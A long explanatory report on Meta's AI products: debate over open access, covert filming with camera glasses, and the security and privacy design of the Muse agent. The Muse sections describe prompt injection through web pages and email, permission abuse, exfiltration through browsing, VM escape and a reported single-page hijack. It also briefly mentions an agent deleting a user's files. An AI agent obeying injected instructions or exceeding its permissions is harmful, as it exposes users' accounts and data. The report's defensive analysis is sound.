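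The first real test will come when a rival releases a clearly better model while Anthropic is waiting. If Anthropic still waits and keeps its customers, Zuckerberg will have a good argument that labs don't need to act together. Meta could also provide evidence by giving evaluators the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, and letting them publish how often Meta delays training, rather than products, over safety.

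### Whether wide access is safer

Other executives share Zuckerberg's fear that a slowdown would concentrate power. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI lab Cohere, objected that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the standards and the speed limit, protected by an antitrust waiver. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but said a few entities must not control it.

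They have a point, but their objection is mainly to who writes the rules. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and a freeze would suit whoever is ahead. Meta was not ahead, and was renting models from some of its competitors. Governments, smaller labs and academics could write the rules instead and still limit the speed of development.

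The case for wide access depends on whether one side's agents can counter the other's before harm is done. Zuckerberg's example of the superintelligent lawyers works because a court hears both sides before it rules. The victims of a biological attack get no such chance to respond. Computer security falls in between, since defenders can use the same model as attackers to find a vulnerability first. Amodei partly agrees with Zuckerberg here, and writes that well-directed AI is likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

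The Hugging Face incident gives reason to doubt that many agents would keep each other in check. Those agents acted, in Amodei's words, as a "fanatically devoted collective". But they shared a task, and personal agents working for different people would not, so the comparison is limited.

How a company provides access also matters. Meta can make Muse refuse a request, fix a flaw for everyone at once, or block an attacker. If it lets people download a model instead, they can remove the safeguards, and Meta cannot recall it. The open models Zuckerberg has promised would give people more power than Muse does, but Meta would be much less able to stop the few who misuse them.

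Researchers can measure part of this. They can give untrained people a dangerous task, let half of them use the model, and compare how far each half gets. For cyberattacks, the most important measure is whether defenders with AI fix security holes faster than attackers with AI exploit them. If they do, that would favor wide access to hacking tools, though it would not be evidence about the risk from pathogens.

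### Whether a hosted agent distributes power

Meta keeps control of the model behind Muse, but Zuckerberg could fairly reply that suppliers keep control of most useful things. Electricity lets people do much more of what they want, even though they don't own the power station. A regulator protects them, and sometimes they can also switch to another supplier.

Muse's users have other suppliers to choose from, but regulation is weak. The accord Zuckerberg drafted gives users no role, and nobody can fine Meta for ignoring it.

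This also makes it hard to interpret a dispute that broke out in November. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and Altman both spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering free will and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

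By that distinction Muse counts as harmless, since booking a table is a task. Amodei says he shares Wang's position, though, and it doesn't specify which humans should be in charge. It would allow a company to control the agents of a billion people, or each of those people to control their own.

Meta could show which of these it means by giving an outside body the power to block changes that users don't want. It could also let users take their agent's memory and instructions to a competitor or to an open Meta model. Muse's users could then leave with most of what they had built, and Zuckerberg's claim to be distributing power would be much easier to believe.

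## The case against glasses with cameras

People who distrust Meta can't avoid walking past strangers in camera glasses the way they can avoid using Muse. Much of the anger at Meta's devices in 2026 came from people who had bought nothing from the company and did not want to appear in anybody's video.

### What a bystander can't see or refuse

People usually have to hold up a phone to film, which Good Law Project, a British campaign group, calls "a clear signal that you're taking footage". Glasses stay on the wearer's face whether they are recording or not. In Sataua's *Instagram cracks down on growing ‘pervert glasses’ problem with Meta Ray-Bans* (2026), Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, called this difference fundamental: "Unless you're literally in front of them, you don't know whether it's recording." The glasses have a small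 recording light, the capture LED, but critics say bystanders overlook it and wearers can disable it.

People can't object to a camera they haven't noticed. In *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026), the lawyer Gene Kang says that someone who sees a raised phone and does nothing may have given implied consent. That is much harder to argue about someone who never knew. In CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses*, Toluwa Omitowoju said, "I had no say." She found out that a man had filmed her when friends sent her the video, which she estimated had more than 200,000 views.

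The glasses also benefit the wearer while putting other people at risk. Jim Waldo, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Hong that companies were making the glasses safe for the buyer but "not making it safe for the people around the consumer". Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and sellers tend to neglect such costs because their customers don't complain about them. Zuckerberg argues that people will reject AI agents that behave badly, but that kind of market pressure does little to protect bystanders, because a wearer may be happy with glasses that harm someone else.

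The person being filmed is often a woman. The law professor Clare McGlynn objects to calling the glasses smart and describes them as "a real threat" to women's daily lives. Her objection holds even if most wearers mean no harm, because a woman on a beach can't tell a tourist's glasses from a harasser's and has to either trust or suspect every wearer.

### Filming women for an audience

Kassy Zanjani, a 25-year-old social worker, was ending a night out at a fast-food restaurant in Vancouver when a man in sunglasses told her she was gorgeous. She said she had a boyfriend, and the man left. A week later a friend sent her a video of the whole conversation, which the man had posted on Instagram. Coffey's *Hit on, then shamed* tells her story and several like it. In February 2025 an American with 1.6 million Instagram followers filmed a British woman, Millie, as she read on Bondi Beach in Sydney.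 That June, a man filmed another woman, Oonagh, in Brighton. Each video had around a million views or more by the time someone sent it to the woman in it.

The women got little help. Oonagh went to Sussex Police, who told her there was nothing they could do. Meta took down Zanjani's video when she complained, but TikTok never answered her.

The videos show that these encounters happened, but the evidence that the women didn't know about the camera is their own testimony. It is much less clear how common such filming is. Good Law Project says the BBC found hundreds of these videos by dozens of influencers. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF found women in Brussels who described the same experience, and The Brussels Times' *Women in Brussels 'filmed without their knowledge'* reported that some footage was allegedly meant for businesses that coach men in "seduction".

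In the most systematic attempt to study the videos, University of Sydney researchers collected 350 that men had posted on Instagram between September 2023 and March 2026. They searched for hashtags and keywords popular with "pickup artists", men who approach women as a performance. Every video showed an unsolicited approach in a public or semi-public place. In a subset of covert videos shot from the man's point of view, the researchers classified about 60% of the interactions as potential harassment, according to the university's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026). Commenters abused the women in around 43% of the videos, and some revealed the women's personal details.

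The 60% does not apply to all 350 videos, although Hong reports it that way. The study also can't show what share of wearers behave like this, because the researchers searched for pickup content. They often couldn't tell whether a video was staged, so they included ones that might be. 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* reported their finding that the more covert the filming seemed, the more serious the harassment was. This correlation could mean that hiding the camera emboldens men, or that men who plan to behave worse are more careful to hide it.

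In May 2026 the BBC reported that a man wearing smart glasses had filmed a woman in a London shopping center. The video drew about 40,000 views, and he then told her that removing it was a "paid service", according to SOFX's *BBC Investigation Exposes Smart Glasses Filming Scheme With Pay-to-Remove Footage Demand* (2026). Gizmodo's *Extortion Using Smart Glasses Is a Thing Now* reports that TikTok deleted the video and banned his account, but the footage reappeared on another site. The man denies trying to extort money, and the Metropolitan Police said they had too little information to take the case further.

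At least one case ended in a conviction. David Williams, 47, pleaded guilty to voyeurism at a court in Warrington, England, in January 2026 after using smart glasses to record sex with a woman without her explicit consent. Other cases are still accusations. Police in Milton, Georgia, say a man used camera glasses to record a 13-year-old girl's bedroom window, according to WSB-TV's *Smart glasses used to spy into teen girl’s bedroom, police say* (2026). Prosecutors in Paris are investigating complaints that men filmed women for profit.

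A bystander can suffer even when nobody has filmed anything. Aniessa Navarro, an influencer in New York, noticed during a bikini wax that the beautician was wearing Meta Ray-Bans. The beautician said the glasses had run out of charge, which may well have been true, but Navarro could not check. She said the thought of it made her feel sick for weeks.

### How "pervert glasses" caught on

The nickname first spread because of a different complaint. Early in 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that contractors in Kenya were reviewing intimate footage from Meta's glasses. Users of the social network Bluesky responded by calling the devices "pervert glasses", and some wanted the name to catch on. Tangermann's *People Are Calling Meta Ray-Bans “Pervert Glasses”* quotes one who wanted to keep repeating it "until our Facebook aunties start calling them that too".

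By July people were using the name for the glasses in pickup and prank videos as well. "Meta Glasses" trended repeatedly that month on Threads, Meta's own network, for "the wrong reasons", according to Engadget's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*. Engadget linked the renewed criticism to the cheaper range Meta had just released and to reports of an unreleased face-recognition feature. The singer Lorde told a festival crowd in Madrid, "Don't get the glasses," according to Social Media Today.

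The name combines two separate problems. Contractors in Nairobi see footage that owners' glasses have sent to Meta, and pickup artists publish footage of strangers. Fixing one problem would do nothing about the other. The name also insults the many owners who use their glasses to listen to podcasts. Even so, Ben Egliston, one of the Sydney researchers, told 404 Media that he was surprised by how firmly it had stuck. He added that public sentiment might put people off wearing the glasses but "is not a governance mechanism".

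### Wearers who have second thoughts

In July Engadget interviewed five people who had once been enthusiastic about the glasses. Danielle, who hosts group trips, had stopped wearing hers after reading about the contractors and the harassment videos, and compared them to "a fancy paper weight". Christian Eisenbarth, a videographer, had never used his outside the house for fear of looking like a creep. Martino Wong sometimes folded his and hung them on his shirt in crowded places to show that he wasn't using them. Will Kujawa was still thinking of buying a pair, but planned to carry ordinary glasses as a backup. Jeremy, a photographer, used his as much as before, but with stricter privacy settings.

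None of the five had received a hostile comment in person, but a correspondent for The Economist had. He had lost the charging case for his Ray-Ban Metas a year earlier and wore them only as sunglasses. At an open-air performance of *A Midsummer Night's Dream* this summer, the parent of a young actor accused him of secretly filming the play. He wasn't, but the parent had no way of knowing that. He wrote in The Economist's *How tech firms hope to beat the backlash against ‘pervert glasses’* (2026) that he has felt creepy wearing them ever since.

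These are anecdotes, and journalists tend to interview people with a story to tell. Creators who spoke to Fast Company Middle East were more nervous about filming but still wore their glasses.

### The replies, and the comparison with phones

Meta's usual reply is that people can do the same things with a phone. When 404 Media asked about men who had filmed themselves propositioning massage-parlor workers, a spokesperson replied, "Curious, would this have been a story had they used the new iPhone?" 404 Media's *What’s the Difference Between AI Glasses and an iPhone?* answers the question at length, and concedes that an iPhone can be more discreet because it has no external light to show that it is recording. Banning camera glasses would not end covert filming, and Meta could also point to cameras hidden in pens or clocks, which are harder to spot than glasses or phones.

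A phone is poorly suited to making the videos that caused the backlash, in which men secretly film women they are talking to. It is hard to aim from a shirt pocket, and a woman is likely to notice if a man films her with it in his hand. Glasses point at whoever he is looking at and leave his hands free, so he can film her face at eye level while she thinks they are just talking. He can start recording with a small gesture or a spoken command, and he can stream live to Instagram.

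The glasses also stay pointed at people for much longer than a phone, which most people take out to film something and then put away. Glasses may record for only a minute in a whole afternoon, but the people nearby don't know which minute. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of privacy between wearers and bystanders, notes that bystanders may assume the recording is continuous.

Unlike hidden cameras, smart glasses give the wearer a plausible excuse. Someone caught with a camera in a pen would find it hard to explain, but someone wearing Ray-Bans with a camera can say he was listening to music, and most wearers who say so will be telling the truth. Glasses therefore make covert filming easier for people who would never have bought a spy camera. Nobody has measured how many such people there are, and that number would settle how much harm the glasses add.

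Another defense is that most wearers do nothing wrong, which is very likely true, since Meta sold 7 million pairs in 2025, according to The Week's *Smart glasses* (2026), and the BBC counted dozens of influencers. But with so many wearers, even a small share can affect many people. If one buyer in 10,000 used the glasses to harass women, and each filmed one woman a week, those 700 buyers would film more than 36,000 women in a year.

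Usefulness is a defense of the camera only for uses that need one. Meta's spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that people value the glasses for music, live translation and hands-free calls. Of these, only translating written signs needs a camera. Filming also needs one, and in RMIT's *The dark side of smartglasses and public surveillance*, Dana McKay of RMIT University in Melbourne gives the example of a parent at a child's soccer game. A parent filming with glasses can watch the game instead of a phone screen.

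Blind and visually impaired people have the best case for keeping the camera, because the glasses use it to describe their surroundings aloud. A skeptical column in The Irish Times (2026) grants this but notes that most buyers don't need such help. Stricter rules on recording could leave this use alone, since describing a street doesn't require posting a video of it, but a complete ban on the glasses would end it. The nickname may already make people suspicious of blind wearers.

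### Google Glass and "social learning"

Critics often predict that Meta's glasses will fail like Google Glass, a head-worn camera and display that appeared in 2013. Bars banned it, people called its wearers "glassholes", and Google's attempt to sell it to the public soon failed. This shows that public disapproval can help make a wearable camera fail, even without new laws. It is weaker evidence about Meta's glasses, which already have millions of wearers. Glass also looked odd, so it is hard to say how much privacy concerns contributed to its failure. Meta and EssilorLuxottica avoided the odd look by putting the camera in familiar Ray-Bans, which are less embarrassing to wear but make the camera harder for other people to notice.

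Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, prefers to compare the glasses to camera phones. He told reporters in June that he remembered the controversy over the first camera phones, and that with glasses, too, "there is this social learning thing that has to happen". He said Meta was trying to be open about what the glasses can do, so that people near a wearer are comfortable too. In *Meta Thinks ‘Social Learning’ Can Fix Smart Glasses’ Privacy Problems*, Pero (2026) agreed that no company can create social norms by itself, but took "social learning" to mean "it's on you". He pointed out that Meta's new range didn't even offer a camera cover.

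Bosworth is probably right that manners will develop. Wong's habit of hanging his glasses on his shirt is an early example, and the EFF advises wearers to check with friends before recording at a gathering. But people learn manners partly from other people's reactions, and a raised phone gets a reaction because everyone can see it. *Mind the Gap* warns that people wearing camera glasses may offend others without realizing it, and that bystanders lack the cues they need to object.

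The people who have changed their habits so far also seem to be the considerate ones. Pickup artists pay more attention to their view counts, and covert videos have earned some men millions of views. Instagram could change that incentive by removing the videos. Its head, Adam Mosseri, promised in July to take down videos that harass people, but almost a month later 404 Media's reporter easily found "pages and pages" of them.

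## Whether people can trust Muse with their accounts

Users choose what to share with Muse, but SiliconANGLE reported that the agent needs access to email, calendars, financial accounts, health apps and smart-home devices to do its work. Someone who hijacked it could read a user's email and spend their money, and a mistake by the agent could do some of the same damage.

Meta limits Muse to people aged 18 and over, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. Most users pay nothing, and Muse carries no advertising. Heavy users can subscribe for $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Meta can train its models on people's conversations with Muse unless they opt out.

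### Booking a table, step by step

Suppose a user asks Muse to book dinner for four on Friday, and one of the guests has a nut allergy. Meta described the parts that would handle this in its launch announcement and in a technical post by one of its vice presidents, Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*. Together they would work roughly like this:

1. The user types the request in the Muse app or in WhatsApp. It goes to that user's Muse Secure VM. A virtual machine, or VM, is a computer simulated in software, with its own files and memory, running on Meta's hardware.
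2. The VM sends the text to the AI model, which returns a plan: check the calendar, find restaurants that can cater for the allergy, compare times and book. Separate programs inspect what goes to and from the model for signs of an attack.
3. Muse looks up Friday in the user's calendar and reads restaurants' websites in a browser. For some services it has a connector, a ready-made link that lets it skip the website.
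4. Muse fills in the booking form. Before anything leaves the VM, Sentinel compares the action with the permissions the user has given, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user.
5. If Sentinel asks, the question goes straight to the user. David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta Superintelligence Labs, says the model doesn't relay it, so an attacker who has manipulated the model cannot reword the question.
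6. If the service requires a login, Sentinel inserts the real credential as the request leaves. The model never receives it.
7. If the restaurant wants a deposit, the payment service Link issues a card number that works only once, and the user's real card number stays hidden.

Muse keeps a log of what it has done and what it plans to do, which the user can read.

Handling the allergy requires judgment as well as security. Muse has to tell the kitchen about the nut allergy and nothing else about the guest's health, which takes the discretion that Zuckerberg says Meta trained into the model. Sentinel can stop a message to a restaurant the user hasn't approved, but once the user approves one, the model largely determines what the message reveals. Leaving the allergy out of the booking could be worse than revealing too much, because a guest can end up in hospital even if every security check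 passes, so the user should read the confirmation.

Muse may not need to ask about the allergy, because it remembers details from earlier conversations. Meta gives the example of an agent that recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. That is convenient for the user, but the friends never signed up for Muse. Users can tell it to forget particular things, but friends would first have to know that it had stored something about them.

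Muse can also act unprompted after the booking, during one of the periodic checks that Zuckerberg calls its heartbeat. On Thursday it might find that a meeting now runs into dinner and suggest a later table. Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase.

Some businesses don't want people to use agents on their services. Axios reported that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A user could therefore lose an account even if Muse works as Meta intended.

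### Instructions hidden in a web page

An AI model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and can confuse the two. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by hiding hostile instructions in something an agent will read, such as a website, an email or a shared document. The agent may then follow them as if they came from its user. For example, an agent looking for a restaurant reads pages written by dozens of strangers, and any of those pages could contain hostile instructions.

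The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three things that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Booking the table involves all three, because Muse has to access the user's plans, read strangers' websites and send information to the restaurant.

Meta's security researchers had proposed a similar test in October 2025. Their *Agents Rule of Two* holds that an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive data or systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule is broader than Willison's warning because it covers harmful actions, such as deleting a user's files, as well as leaks.

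Meta acknowledged in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers the first version of the model, that Muse Spark was susceptible to prompt injection when it worked as an agent, as were many competing models. Sheasha writes that Meta has trained Muse's model to be aware of such attacks. Meta still designed the rest of the system on the assumption that an attacker may already be influencing the agent.

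The first defense is isolation. The agent runs in a closed compartment of the VM, and taking full control of that compartment does not give an attacker control of the rest of the machine, which holds Sentinel and the stored passwords. Each user has a separate machine. If this works, a hijacked agent can't reach other people's data or switch off its own supervision. It can still reach the files in its own compartment, because Muse needs them to be useful.

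Hiding the credentials stops an attacker from stealing a password, but the agent can still use the account, so an attacker who manipulates the agent could get in that way. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, hides credentials in a comparable way, and its developers warn in their documentation that this neither prevents misuse of a service the user has authorized nor protects other private information.

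Sentinel addresses part of this, since every outgoing action has to pass it. But a permission covers a type of action, so an attack can use a type the user has already allowed. If a user has allowed Muse to email a colleague, Sentinel will allow an email to that colleague even if the user wouldn't have wanted its contents sent. Browsing is harder to control, because even a request for a web page can carry information to the site's owner. Asking the user before opening every page would make the agent useless, but a blanket permission to browse would let an attack send out the user's information through these requests.

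The single-use card number limits an attacker to one payment, but that payment may still be one the user didn't want. Link's protections cover lost or damaged goods and returns on eligible purchases, so they would help someone return an unwanted sweater but probably not recover a deposit paid to the wrong restaurant.

Email is therefore the riskiest account to connect. Anyone can send text to a user's inbox, which also receives password-reset links for most of the user's other accounts. Meta lets people choose whether Muse can only read their mail or also send it. Choosing "read only" is sensible, but Muse could still send information out through its browser.

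Defenses are improving, at least for other agents. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios on coding agents in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's newer models, according to the results Willison quoted. He wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem. The result is encouraging but doesn't guarantee safety, because real attackers aren't limited to 72 scenarios and can keep adapting until something works. The tests also covered different models doing different work from Muse's. Muse's users would learn more from a similar test of Muse, with testers free to adapt their attacks and publish the results.

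Meta's layered design matches what the industry recommends. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes safeguards for the model, the surrounding system and the tools, and lists technical problems that still need research.

### The trouble with asking permission

Approval works as a safeguard only if people read what they approve. Someone who has approved many harmless requests will probably approve the next one without reading it, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue. Meta's executives told Axios they were mindful of the problem, and Meta's solution is for Muse to ask less often. Muse requires approval for sensitive actions but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorized. Users can limit a permission to one service, one transaction or a period of time.

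This is a reasonable compromise, but it fits poorly with the Rule of Two, because a person who gives permission on Monday can't account for a hostile page that Muse will read on Wednesday. For a task that involves private data, strangers' websites and an outgoing message, the safest time to ask for permission is after Muse has finished reading and just before it acts. Advance permission makes more sense for tasks that lack one of the three, such as sorting photos that never leave the VM.

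Even people who know the risks can give an agent too much freedom. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. This is a single case, and OpenClaw lacked Muse's safeguards. But if someone at an AI company can make this mistake, so can the typical user Meta hopes to attract, who has never thought about agent permissions.

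Users can also give Muse access to accounts that aren't only theirs. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, points out that an employee can connect a work inbox or another business service to Muse without the company's help. The employee gets a log of what the agent did, but Columbus found no equivalent for the employer. Controls that look only for the usual sign-in permissions would also miss an employee who gave Muse an API key, a code that lets one program use another.

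Columbus got a working app for tracking business deals from seven requests in plain language, and in a separate test Muse wrote a row into a live Google spreadsheet in nine seconds. The tests show that an employee needs no technical skill to put an agent to work on company data, and many employees will find that tempting. The spreadsheet belonged to a personal account, so it's unclear whether a company's own controls would have caught the change.

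### What Meta can read

Meta can see inside the machines people use today, despite Zuckerberg's claim that even Meta can't. Singleton has acknowledged that staff would technically be able to look at users' Muse data, though company policy bars them from doing so. The policy offers some protection, since an employee who broke it could lose their job. But Meta can change the policy, and a court can order the company to hand over data it can read.

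The claim fits the Muse Confidential VM, a product Meta has promised. Meta says it will encrypt the whole machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds. In the interview that 龙 published in late September, Zuckerberg used this version as his example of a machine Meta can't see into, and said it was still in development. At launch, Meta scheduled it for "later this year", but it had apparently not arrived by early December.

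Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations or data from the VM with its advertising systems, but users can't check this either. Until the confidential version ships, the promise is "a policy rather than a property of the system", as *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) puts it.

Muse also does some of its work outside the user's private computer. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) compared Meta's description with measurements from a real account, which showed two virtual processors, about 8 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of storage. Those specifications are similar to a modest laptop's and far too low to run a leading AI model. According to the article, the model, and sometimes the browser, runs outside the user's virtual machine (VM). Sheasha likewise says that the VM sends out limited data when the model needs it and for technical monitoring.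 Conversations therefore routinely leave the private machine, although they stay with Meta.

Encrypting users' data so that Meta can't read it would do little to prevent prompt injection. The agent has to read the data to work with it, so an attacker who controls the agent can read it too. The confidential version would address the concerns of people who distrust Meta, but the risk from hostile websites would stay about the same.

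### Flaws found since the launch

Researchers found several ways past Muse's defenses in its first three months. The most worrying for people who use it for everyday tasks, such as booking a table, came in November, when researchers at NebuSec showed that a single malicious web page could hijack the agent. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they showed they could steal conversations and take over the cloud machine. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, called it a chain of flaws, meaning an attacker had to combine several weaknesses. NebuSec says the flaws are now fixed. But Muse has to read unfamiliar web pages to do its work, so users could hardly have avoided the risk by being careful.

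Meta had dealt with another serious flaw just before the launch. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that it could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. In a VM escape, a program breaks out of its virtual machine into the systems around it, which giving each user a separate machine should prevent. The episode supports Zuckerberg's statement that Meta worked on safety before releasing Muse, but it also suggests that several months of that work nearly missed a flaw in the most important safeguard.

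In late September an outside researcher reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). Meta responded by adding clearer safety warnings to Muse (The News International, *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure*, 2026). The warnings may persuade people to connect fewer accounts, which would limit the damage from the next flaw, but they can't help anyone recognize a hostile page that only the agent reads.

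A different kind of problem affected the Mac app, which Meta released on 17 September. With the user's permission, the app can read local files, messages, notes and the calendar. Four days after the release, Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who once worked for the US National Security Agency, disclosed that malware already running on a Mac could take control of the user's agent. Columbus reports that in Wardle's demonstration the hijacked agent revealed the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day. Singleton stressed that the flaw did not let anyone attack a Mac remotely, and the protections in the cloud held. Wardle replied that an attacker could trick a user into running the malware. Malware on a Mac is harmful even without Muse, but a connected agent lets it reach more, including accounts and devices beyond the Mac.

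Researchers found all of these flaws, and the reports don't describe criminals using them to rob Muse's users. At launch, Meta opened its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, to everyone. Rewards go up to $300,000, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. A new product with a large bounty will produce more reports than an old one that nobody examines, so the number of flaws is weak evidence that Muse is less secure than its rivals. It matters more that together they threatened the VM, private conversations and Meta's internal systems, which the design exists to protect. For now it seems reasonable for people to let Muse see their calendar and to approve each booking themselves, but hard to justify connecting a main email account or a bank account.

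### What employees and reviewers found

Many everyday failures involve no attacker. Around the launch, Reuters saw complaints from Meta employees about exposed photos, forced logouts and monitoring that stopped. The exposed photos are the most serious of these because, unlike a logout, the exposure can't be undone once other people have seen them.

Companies test products on their staff to find such faults, so the complaints don't show how often customers run into them. Meta has been fairly open about the general problem. Sheasha writes that when employees first gave the agent access to their inboxes and calendars, it "didn't always work out as planned", and that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". He expects the safety systems to make mistakes rarer and less harmful, but doesn't say how rare.

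Reviewers have mostly liked Muse as a product. Radochia, who had been slow to warm to AI, found the agent "actually pretty good" in *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (2026). He praised it for putting new users at ease, with no blank page to fill or tricks to learn, and recommended it as a starting point for people new to AI. The Week called it "genuinely impressive". TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* concludes that personal agents will probably change the world.

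Others doubted that Muse was worth having. *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory* (Moore, 2026), published earlier on the same site, adds in its full headline that the people who designed Muse "don't do real work". In late November, *Extended musings on Meta Muse* (Bell, 2026) placed Muse at the front of a more "immersive and intrusive" kind of AI. Both object less to how well Muse performs than to how much of life it takes over, so better software won't resolve their objection.

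A good week with Muse is very weak evidence that it is safe, though it is decent evidence that it is useful. If Muse made a damaging mistake in one of every thousand tasks, a reviewer who gave it 50 tasks would have about a 95% chance of seeing none. Meta can measure this much better than a reviewer can, and it could publish how often users reverse Muse's actions and how often Sentinel blocks an action.

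### How many people use it

The various figures for Muse's popularity count different things:

| Figure | When | What it measures | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500,000 users | First week | People who used Muse, as The Information reported | How many came back |
| 2.5 million downloads | First 13 days | Sensor Tower's figure for copies of the app | Use through the web or WhatsApp, or whether people opened the app |
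| "Millions" | About two weeks | People who had tried Muse, according to Zuckerberg | What counts as trying it |
| Top of Apple's App Store | September | Popularity compared with other apps at the time | The number of users |
| More than 10 million accounts | By 21 October | People in the United States and Canada who had signed up | How many still use Muse |

The download figure, which Columbus cites, makes Zuckerberg's "millions" more believable because it comes from an outside analytics firm and dates from two days before his keynote. It is harder to reconcile with The Information's number. If both figures counted the same thing, Muse would have gained half a million users in its first seven days and two million in the next six. The app's rise to the top of the store may explain some of that jump, but some of it is probably people who downloaded the app and never used it.

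The account total, ten million sign-ups in six weeks, is the newest and largest figure, and it comes from Meta. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) also reports that 3.64 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps on an average day. Meta can put a free product in front of billions of people, so the sign-ups may owe as much to distribution as to enthusiasm.

Signing up also takes very little trust, because someone can open an account and ask Muse for a recipe without connecting anything. The number of people who have given it access to their email or bank account would be a much better measure of trust, but Meta's figure of 10 million doesn't separate them from people who have connected nothing.

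## Whether the Muse Charm and Muse on glasses offer more than a phone

People can already give Muse errands from a phone. Since December, Meta has also sold a separate device for this, the Muse Charm, and it plans to bring Muse to its smart glasses and VR glasses. Buyers will want to know what these devices add to a phone.

### The Charm on sale

Meta opened US orders for the Charm on 1 December and launched it two days later at $299 (Clover, *Meta Launches $299 Muse Charm*, 2026). In September, Meta had only a few working units and promised to ship in time for the holidays, which it did ten weeks later. People can buy a Charm at Meta's stores or ask Muse to order one, according to Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026), but the headline of Bell (2026), *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299*, presents asking Muse as a requirement.

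The Charm is small enough for a keychain. Its roughly 2-inch OLED touchscreen mainly shows the owner's Muse character, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026). The owner presses a button on the side and speaks. The button also reads fingerprints, according to Hutchinson's *Muse Charm launches in the US* (2026). This should make it harder for someone who finds a lost Charm to give orders to its owner's agent.

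Meta says the Charm's battery lasts up to 24 hours. The device connects over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or its own 5G link, and the price includes 12 months of Verizon mobile service. It is less clear whether it has a camera. After Connect, *Meta's Muse Charm has everyone captivated with its Tamagotchi style* (Diaz, 2026) listed a camera and a microphone, but Meta has promoted the finished product mainly for talking and taking notes.

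The Charm is the first product from a design studio that Alan Dye and Billy Sorrentino built at Meta after leaving Apple a year ago, according to Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026). By 5 December it had been on sale for two days, too short a time for a reviewer to learn whether the battery really lasts a day or whether people still carry it after the novelty fades.

### What Meta showed in September and what it has delivered

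Much of what Meta announced for Muse at Connect was software. Some of it has arrived.

| Feature | At Connect, September 2026 | By 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Charm | Shown; promised for the holidays | On sale in the United States |
| Live voice conversation | Promised soon | Rolling out in the Muse app since 5 November |
| Customizable character | Shown | Expressive avatars rolling out since 5 November; also on the Charm |
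| Live video conversation | Announced | Unclear |
| Partners, including OpenTable, Spotify and Ticketmaster | Announced | Meta says people use Muse for bookings and groceries; availability by partner unclear |
| Muse on smart glasses | Previewed | Unclear |
| Muse in the VR operating system | Planned | VR Glasses due in spring 2027 |

Partners matter because some businesses, such as Resy, don't want agents on their sites. An agreement with OpenTable lets Muse book with the company's approval. But such an agreement helps Muse on every device, so it isn't a reason to buy a Charm.

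The Charm works mainly by voice, which was also already available on phones. Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) announced voice for the phone app four weeks before the Charm went on sale.

The evidence is mixed on whether Muse already works on Meta's glasses. When Muse launched in September, Axios reported that support for the glasses was "coming soon". In its launch text for the Charm, quoted by Hutchinson, Meta says Muse can help "even when you're away from your phone or computer" or not wearing the glasses. This suggests that people can reach Muse through their glasses, but doesn't announce it. A day later, Siegler (2026), in *Third Time's a Muse Charm*, still counted the Ray-Bans among the Muse devices that Meta intends to launch.

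### From a question to an errand

Suppose someone wearing camera glasses walks past a concert poster. With the assistant that Meta has offered on its glasses so far, she can ask when the concert is and hear the date, and the exchange ends there. If Muse works on glasses as Meta has described it, she could ask for two tickets, provided she is free that night. The errand would go roughly like this:

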